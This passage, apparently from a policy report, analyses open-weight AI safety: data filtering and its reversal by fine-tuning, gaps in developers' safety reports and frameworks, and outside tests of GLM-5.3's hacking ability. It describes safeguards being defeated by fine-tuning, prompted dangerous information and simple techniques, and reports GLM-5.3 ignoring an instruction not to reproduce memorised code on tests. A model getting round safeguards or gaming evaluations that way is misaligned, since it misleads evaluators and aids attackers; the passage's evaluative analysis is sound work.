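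The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing among the four answers would score 25%. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, or learn them from fewer examples.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledged that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. Attackers can connect an open-weight model to the internet, and browsing had contributed much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. The researchers found that filtering worked well alongside circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of the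 defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with dangerous information in the prompt.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. It learns from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text, and can predict the effects of genetic changes or generate new sequences. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data to avoid spreading the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease. Two groups of researchers have since examined whether the exclusion was effective in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

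Black, Hanke and colleagues from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford concluded in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that further training could restore some of the ability a model lacked because of excluded training data. They compared the original model with a copy retrained on the missing kind of data and a control copy retrained on other data.

The first measure was perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed evenly among DNA's four letters would score 4. On viruses that none of the models had seen, the median was 3.83 for the original, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the retrained model. The control and retrained models did not differ significantly, but only 12 viruses were available for the comparison. The retrained model improved much more, to 2.16, on the viruses in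 its own training data, though some of that improvement may be memorisation.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help an unseen virus evade immunity. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a mutation with this effect above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The original and control models did no better than guessing. The retrained model scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for this purpose scored 0.8.

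Excluding the data did leave the original model with almost no ability on either measure, and retraining produced only part of the missing ability. Black and colleagues may have underestimated the recovery, because limited computing power forced them to use a cut-down version of the model. They also tested only its predictions, not the sequences it could generate, which are closer to what worried the developers.

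Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their evaluation, BioRiskEval, involved researchers from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and other organisations. They found that the model could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that it held some relevant information even before retraining. The second finding is more damaging because it means that excluding the data had not fully kept the knowledge out of the model in the first place.

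Two of the researchers, Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson, describe the limits of these results with Matthew Siegel in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. The model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. Squaring that correlation suggests the predictions capture roughly 4% of the variation. The researchers call this far too low for reliable malicious use. Their data on how severe a disease viruses cause came only from influenza A, so the findings may not apply to other virus families.

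Wei, Siegel and Henderson also write that the original Evo 2 performed on par with unfiltered models. They show a comparison with ESM2, a smaller model trained on proteins instead of DNA. Two such different models could get similar scores for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding the viruses. To measure that effect, someone would have to train a copy of Evo 2 with the viruses included, just as O'Brien and colleagues trained unfiltered copies of their language models. Such a copy might be dangerous, so outsiders have good reason not to make one, but without it the filter's effect remains unmeasured.

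The evidence favours the critics' view that leaving dangerous data out of training does not guarantee that a model will lack the ability. Two teams using different tests found that some of the ability could be recovered. Neither team has shown, or claims, that the recovered ability would help an attacker. An attacker interested in the mutation task would do better with the specialised tool.

Weak average performance is not entirely reassuring, however. Black and colleagues point out that failure matters much less in misuse than in medicine. A vaccine developer needs the vaccine to work, while an attacker could accept many useless designs to get one that works. Black and colleagues propose "rule-out" tests sensitive enough to show that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Researchers studying these models have mostly looked for evidence that a harm is present.

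They also acknowledge that leaving out data on viruses makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, and speed in vaccine design matters most during a pandemic. This drawback affects every legitimate user, while a skilled attacker may be able to reverse the filtering.

### How durable filtering can be

*Deep Ignorance* found filtering highly resistant to retraining, while BioRiskEval found that excluded knowledge could come back quickly. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two papers tested different kinds of model and measured success differently. The researchers largely agree on policy. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a promising layer of defence that needs others around it, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson call it a useful first step. Their main disagreement is over how much a developer can claim based on filtering alone.

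Resistance to 10,000 steps sounds formidable, but the steps were cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 chip running at a realistic speed could do this in about nine hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $20, and even an inefficient attacker would probably spend no more than a few hundred dollars. Assembling the text and learning how to use it might cost more than the computing. The filter clearly made an attack more expensive than earlier safeguards did, but one person could still afford it.

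The cost would be higher for a larger model. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, 15 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have, so each token would take about 15 times as much computation. An attacker would also need many chips just to hold the full model. But a larger model may need fewer tokens to relearn what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, so their results cannot show which effect would be stronger.

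The protection from any filter also has a limit, because once retraining a filtered model costs as much as building an equally capable one from scratch, an attacker can build one instead. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training, so in principle filtering could become far more durable before reaching that limit. The limit falls as chips and training methods improve, so a filter that is adequate on the day of release may be inadequate a few years later, and the developer cannot replace the published weights.

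Filtering can therefore support a claim that a model will be harder to misuse, especially for attackers who would not or could not retrain it. A claim that the model cannot provide the dangerous help at all needs much stronger evidence. The developer would have to test the filtered model after retraining it, after giving it access to search, and after doing both, because the combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot has published no such results for K3.1 Pro.

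## What the published safety reports leave out

Outsiders checking a developer's safety claim rely mainly on two kinds of document. A model card or safety report describes the tests of one release, while a safety framework sets out how a company will judge its models and what it will do about dangerous ones. Critics have found that many of these documents omit either the test results or the rule for interpreting them. Some also suspect that the results have little effect on companies' decisions.

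### Which score would have stopped the release?

Fixing a threshold before testing is good practice because it keeps a developer from quietly changing the threshold after seeing the score. A developer that fixes its conclusion before testing would call the model safe whatever the tests showed. The two can look alike from outside, since both end with an announcement that the model is below the threshold. One way to tell them apart is to ask which score would have stopped the release. A developer with a real threshold can answer this, though the answer may be complicated.

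An announcement that a model is safe tells readers something only if the developer would have been less likely to make it about a dangerous model:

odds of danger after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of the announcement if it is safe)

Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer's tests would lead it to announce safety for 20% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, the announcement should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If the developer would announce safety in every case, the estimate should stay at 10%. Published scores would still be useful in that case, because readers could draw their own conclusions from them. A report with neither scores nor a threshold gives readers almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

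Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote in June 2025 that test results probably wouldn't affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. This came close to accusing companies of deciding on their conclusions in advance, but it was an expectation, and Stein-Perlman gave no example of a company doing so.

Some companies have acted on bad results. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out uplift. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training after noticing how good the model was becoming at hacking. But none of these companies cancelled an open release. A developer can respond to a bad result for a closed model by adding safeguards and still sell it, but users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so a bad result may mean not releasing the weights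 at all. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to hope for a reassuring result, which gives readers more reason to ask what a bad one would have looked like.

### Llama 4's missing results

Meta's documents for Llama 4 do not answer that question. According to a copy of the model card kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records technology companies' policies, Meta gave extra attention to three "critical risk areas": help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, child safety, and help with cyberattacks. Meta said it regularly had people try to provoke harmful answers and used what it learned to improve its benchmarks and safety training. That is a reasonable way to make a model behave better, but it is not a test the model could pass or fail.

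Stein-Perlman complained that Meta said it had tested the Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not share the results. A general reluctance to publish figures does not easily explain the omission, because Meta gave detailed figures on other subjects. In its model card, which NVIDIA also hosts as *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta reported that initial training took 7.38 million GPU hours and that it had tested image understanding with up to five images at once.

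Five months later, Meta published some biology scores for one Llama 4 model, Maverick, as a comparison in its report on Code World Model. Maverick did about as well as expert virologists on the text-only virology questions. A good score on written questions is weak evidence of danger, but by leaving the results out in April 2025, Meta avoided having to explain why a model that scored this well posed no serious biological risk.

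Most of Stein-Perlman's analysis concerned closed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies did publish results, and the complaint was that they rarely explained why the results implied safety:

- OpenAI reported strong biology scores for o3 and said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain how it knew that they had not got there.
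- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests in this area without comparing them with human performance.
- Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant.
- OpenAI said that its models could not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. One of its systems solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be high enough.

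Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not said what results would change its conclusion. None of this shows that an open-weight developer misread its results. But the point about o3 also applies to an open model, because OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3.

### OpenAI's private thresholds

OpenAI has published a definition of High capability in biology, but not the test scores that would meet it. When METR reviewed the fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, it asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence.

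METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its study. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Researchers pre-register a rule by recording it before they see the results, to stop themselves from choosing a convenient one afterwards. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

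METR answered that pre-registration can be done well or badly, and that ideally a developer would publish its thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It acknowledged that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, it suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses it.

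OpenAI's two answers are compatible. Its policy treats test scores as indications and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement, so it could have set a threshold for each test and still weighed the results together. If it did, some combination of scores would have counted strongly against releasing gpt-oss, and the charge that the conclusion was set in advance would be wrong. But readers have only OpenAI's word that it set thresholds, and they cannot tell how close the model came. This matters because fine-tuned gpt-oss performed much like o3, which was near the threshold. OpenAI mentioned such thresholds only for biology and chemistry, so its answer does not cover the cyber claim.

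OpenAI asked METR to judge only whether the justification for the thresholds was clear, not whether the thresholds were right, and METR found the justification unclear. OpenAI could have met this objection by showing METR the thresholds in confidence, since METR was already under a nondisclosure agreement.

### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates what companies have committed to do. In its July 2025 ratings, Meta scored 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%, and just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

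SaferAI then published a fuller study of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It assessed each company against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, and a company's overall score is the average of its four group scores. The last column gives the score a company would get by adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

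| Group of criteria | What it covers | Meta | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 23% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds | 27% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 20% | 21% | 54% |
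| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them and what the company discloses | 15% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 21% | 18% | 51% |

Meta came fourth of the twelve companies. It scored highest for mapping how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and naming the outcomes it wanted to prevent. Its worst marks included 10% for measures to protect model weights from theft. It also got 10% for its safeguard thresholds, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and that most relied on undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift".

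The ranking leaves out many of the best-known open-weight developers because they had no framework to rate. Mistral AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. Meta's score of 21% is poor by SaferAI's standard but better than having no framework to assess.

Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspension. They recommend setting the thresholds by "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. The framework takes its descriptions of unacceptable outcomes from an earlier document, but its own rule includes no test score that would put a model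 in the red zone. The same model could also change zones as society's defences improve, which is sensible in principle but makes the rule harder for outsiders to check.

Later ratings used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which came last. No company scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek also described an April 2026 assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta by the University of California, Berkeley. Its recommendations included stronger documentation of risk assessment.

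### What a low score shows about a release

A low SaferAI score means a company has made few firm commitments, so outsiders cannot use its framework to predict what it will do or to show later that it broke a promise. It does not mean that any particular model is dangerous, since a company with a poor framework can still release a harmless one. Companies can also ignore a good framework. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

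Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They looked only at the frameworks, so a company could have strong internal practices that earned no credit. They checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The scoring also involved judgement, although they published their reasons for all 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework, an apparent conflict of interest.

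The ranking depends considerably on the method. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI's study put Meta slightly ahead. Both can be right, because Meta wrote a fairly detailed framework in February 2025 but released Llama 4 two months later without publishing an assessment against it. For critics of that release, the missing results are better evidence than Meta's score.

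### "Uniquely enable"

Critics of Meta's 2025 framework objected most to its condition for stopping development, which applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with a clear commitment to stop, but pointed out that the condition measures risk against what is already possible rather than by the harm a model could do.

Critics who cite only Meta's "uniquely enable" standard make its rule for publishing weights sound looser than it was. Meta had also promised to withhold a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario.

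Meta's risk category definitions did leave a gap, though. Suppose model A is already available and enables a small group to carry out one of Meta's scenarios, and Meta then builds an equally capable model B. Model B is not in the top category, Critical, because it does not uniquely enable the scenario. It is not in the next category, High, which is labelled "Do not release", because that category covers a model that gives significant uplift but "does not enable" any scenario. The remaining category, Moderate, allows release and requires that a model give no significant uplift. Model B meets that requirement if Meta counts model A among the tools attackers already have. The definitions allowed this reading, though Meta may not have intended it.

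Other companies besides Meta also judge their models against competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks take competitors' models into account. The brief accepts that measuring a model's added risk against some baseline, such as having no AI model at all, is often appropriate. A company that uses its competitors' models as the baseline should say which models it will compare with and how large a difference would count.

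### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new framework, a model reaches High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. The "uniquely enable" criterion remains only as one of two ways to reach Critical.

A less visible change closes most of the gap. Both versions cover only "net new" outcomes, which nobody can currently cause. The 2025 version judged this by what people could do with existing tools and resources, and the new one adds "but without access to general-purpose AI". Other companies' models therefore no longer count toward what people can already do, so Meta can't drop an outcome from its list because a rival has made it feasible.

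Meta now states which hacking score would stop a release. It first gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not release it before running harder tests. The High rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

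The 75% figure is stricter than it looks, because one success in ten attempts is enough to solve a challenge. If p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the trigger is reached when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

which gives p of about 13%. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench problems with ten attempts each, or 25%. Meta names Cybench as a possible source of simple challenges, so that model would probably have passed, unless its successes were concentrated in one category.

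Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report for every frontier model it releases, open or closed. The reports are to include test results, comparisons with human experts where available, and details of how Meta tried to bring out the model's abilities. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta will train the model in dangerous skills to estimate an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. These commitments cover much of what critics found missing from the reports on Llama 4 and Code World Model.

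The biology rules are much vaguer. Meta says it will compare models with domain experts "where possible", but sets no score at which a model counts as High. Its clearest biology figures are for refusals. For example, it would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous requests, and 40% of the time when users try to trick it. Such figures mean little for an open model, though they are some use for a closed one.

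Some of the wording is also softer. The action for Critical has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it does not define. The practical difference may be small, because the old version also allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards.

Meta has so far applied the new framework mainly to a closed model. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, the first model Meta reported on under the framework, as a turn away from the company's open-weights strategy. Meta said in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could not rule out that the updated model, without safeguards, was High in both biology and cybersecurity. It released the model because it judged that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

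That report is good evidence that Meta's process can produce an unwelcome finding. If Meta wanted to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, it would have to make a choice it has not yet publicly faced. It could not rely on safeguards that users can remove, so its own rules would require it to find other protections, show that the model should not be rated High after all, or keep the weights private.

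### How model reports compare with the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, lists 28 things that a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. They fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, how it was built and marked, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a baseline such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results. Under one item in the last category, developers should state what results would have proved their conclusion wrong, including which score would have stopped the release, and whether they set these conditions before testing.

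Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025 on closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. In particular, no report specified what would have changed its conclusion, gave an example question or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

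Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. This suggested no progress, but when SecureBio used the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

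Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published too little about their chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison, or had released no report for their main model. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about open-weight developers, and it would be wrong to quote its figures against them.

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one from each organisation, and looked for five kinds of safety measure suited to open weights. Six reports mentioned removing harmful training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documents described tests of deliberately altered copies of the model. None of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering, releasing a model in stages or tracing its later use. For DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, they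 found no mention of any of the five. They caution that developers may have taken measures without reporting them, and that they did not judge the quality of the reported measures.

The most important STREAM question also applies to each open release. Where a developer did not say what result would have contradicted its claim, the last column of the table gives one inferred from the claim.

| Release | Safety results published | Result that would have contradicted the claim |
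|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Conclusions of the weapons-planning trial, without scores or sample size | A statistically significant gain; Meta did not say how large a gain it could detect |
| Llama 4 | None in the model card | Unknown |
| gpt-oss | Scores before and after fine-tuning, compared with experts and other models | Scores above thresholds that OpenAI keeps private |
| Code World Model | Scores for the model and three rivals, with margins of error for some tests | A clear lead over existing open models |
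| GLM-5.3 | No safety tests in the model card | None, because Z.ai did not claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores from an in-house hacking test | Overtaking the best closed models at hacking |

By this measure, reporting on open models has not steadily improved. The gpt-oss and Code World Model reports were far more informative than the Llama 4 card published a few months earlier, but a year later Z.ai published less than either report had, for a model it advertised as much better at hacking. The claims about Code World Model and Kimi K3.1 Pro are easier to check than OpenAI's absolute claim because they make comparisons with named or identifiable models, and those models set the threshold.

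Other researchers have asked for less than STREAM does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for open releases that includes the effort needed to bypass a model's protections but makes quantitative safety evidence optional. Small developers would find this easier, but a card without figures could repeat the main fault of Llama 4's card.

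### How far secrecy and judgement excuse the gaps

Developers have two good reasons to withhold some information. A full set of questions about biological weapons, or exact instructions for retraining a model to answer them, could help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test unreliable. OpenAI was right to describe its fine-tuning of gpt-oss only in general terms.

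These reasons do not apply to most of the missing information. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the number of teams in Meta's weapons-planning trial, or from a model's average score and the experts' score on the same test. For sensitive details, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the dangerous parts removed, and showing the full method to an independent party who can confirm that the testing was sound. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation when a developer withholds details for security. In its new framework, Meta similarly promises to explain, as far as it safely can, why it has removed something.

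Keeping secret the exact score at which it would withhold a model does not protect against a developer gaming that threshold, because its own staff know the score anyway. They might still be tempted to train the model to stay just below it, or to choose tests on which the model does badly. This risk is a reason to keep some test questions from the staff who train the model, as Meta says it does, but not to hide the threshold from everyone else.

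Developers also argue that no single number can show whether a model is safe, and the evidence supports them. Novices had little success in the laboratory even with models that scored high on biology tests, and a model's hacking score can jump when someone adds a few tools. A company that followed a rigid threshold could hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement. They ask only that a company publish beforehand what kind of evidence would indicate a higher risk, and the company would not have to commit to acting on that evidence automatically.

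OpenAI could have said, for example, that it would reconsider releasing gpt-oss if the fine-tuned model beat the experts on all the biology tests, or clearly outperformed every other open model. That would have left room for judgement and still given readers a standard to hold OpenAI to. Meta's hacking rules show that a company can publish a numerical trigger and leave the final decision to further tests.

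Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so each precise promise creates another way to break the law. This explains some of the vagueness but doesn't excuse it, because much of the point of publishing promises is to be held to them.

Meta argued in its 2025 framework that publishing a model lets the wider community assess its abilities independently, so nobody has to rely on the developer's report. Closed developers lack this defence, and access to the weights does make missing results easier to replace. But outsiders can usually start testing only once the weights are public, when a bad result can no longer stop the release.

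## Outside tests of released models

Meta was right that publishing a model lets outsiders test it. Anyone studying a closed model needs the company's permission, and usually its help in switching off filters. With an open-weight model, testers can run the same files an attacker would and check one another's work. They have no stake in the model's launch, and they can run the same tests on models from several companies.

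The drawback of these tests is that their results arrive after the weights are public. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, finished assessing it about three weeks later, on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). Late results can still help people who defend computer systems, and they may influence decisions about the next model.

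Several groups tested GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release, so readers can compare their findings with Z.ai's claims and with one another.

### What Z.ai said about GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it published results that put the model slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws but well behind at exploiting flaws. eWeek gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and Mythos 5 a score of 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

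Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 calls the hacking ability "emergent", which suggests that it arose by itself. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts may be true, because training in finding flaws could have improved exploitation more than Z.ai expected. The card also says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training.

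According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from Chinese security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article describes the work as red-teaming, which normally means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. But the published result is that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 of other people's software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium to high risk. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but it does not measure how well the model resists misuse.

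Z.ai conceded that the new abilities "create clear dual-use risks", in a statement that traeai reproduces from a Wired story. It said this was why it let selected security partners evaluate the model first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai designed its safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their most capable hacking models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their registration requirement is permanent, while Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks.

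### CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. It estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

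Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. A blog post by the web host Donweb, *GLM-5.3*, summarises the main result: the model produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Claude Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that 1.5-point gap is about 4.6 points, so the test cannot show which model is better.

Mythos Preview was an old model by then, as Anthropic had announced it in April. The later Mythos 5 had comfortably beaten GLM-5.3 in the exploitation scores that Z.ai itself published. GLM-5.3 had nearly matched an April model, which fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag and does not mean that it had caught up with the best closed models. Anthropic's choice of comparison was still reasonable, because it had withheld Mythos Preview from general release over its hacking ability, and people wanted to know whether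 anyone could now download an equally capable model.

Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and that simple techniques usually defeated them. They concluded that these weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that defenders benefit from the same abilities. This conclusion overstates the importance of the safeguards. A skilled attacker could have trained away even strong ones, so the decision to publish the weights mattered more.

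In October the security research company Irregular reported on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required a model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in those three the model broke into one application, used it to reach internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, but the scenarios were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

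Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of this kind. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorized the original program can look for changes instead of working out what is wrong. In further tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models had also relied on memorized code, so the problem affects comparisons between models as well as individual scores. It applies to the search for planted flaws and gives no particular reason to doubt the three completed attacks.

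Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. Its best available answer to the critics is the argument it made at the launch, reported by Baptista and Chen, that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. That is a serious argument for publishing the weights, but it does not address the finding about safeguards. Z.ai's November framework suggests that the company stood by its approach.

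### How a test set-up nearly hid the ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost reached a badly wrong result when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the benchmark Z.ai had used, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model writes attack code and submits it to a marking tool, which runs it and records what it achieved. Each submission can earn up to 16 points, with full marks for arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any code.

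At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The institute checked the records and found that the model had never called the marking tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, which controlled whether the model received its earlier reasoning again at each step, whether that reasoning stayed in its working context, and whether the software explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. The average rose to 8.34 points. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not tell how much each had contributed.

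The table converts the scores to percentages of full marks.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Less than half as much | Not stated |
| Japan's institute, first set-up | 3.8% | 17.5% | One |
| Japan's institute, corrected set-up | 52.1% | 21.0% | One |
| CAISI | About 61% | 24.4%, in a joint test with the UK | Best of three for GLM-5.3 |

An honest independent tester can still underestimate a model because it knows less than the developer about how to run it. Here the mistake was easy to notice because the new model had scored below the old one and Z.ai had already published a much higher figure. If a model had no published scores, a tester might have reported 3.8% as a reassuring result.

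The corrected results agree closely with Z.ai's. CAISI's figure is higher, probably in part because it counted the best of three attempts. All three testers also found that GLM-5.3 scored at least twice as high as GLM-5.2. Independent testing has therefore supported Z.ai's figures for its model's hacking ability, but it has not done the same for Meta's weapons-planning trial for Llama 3.1.

In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole run cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $97 per success. The attacks targeted V8 alone, without the sandbox and other barriers that protect a real browser. The flaws were also publicly known, so the model's training data may have included fixes or even attack code. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute also warned that failure under one set of conditions does not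 prove that a model lacks the ability.

### The modest result for Kimi K3

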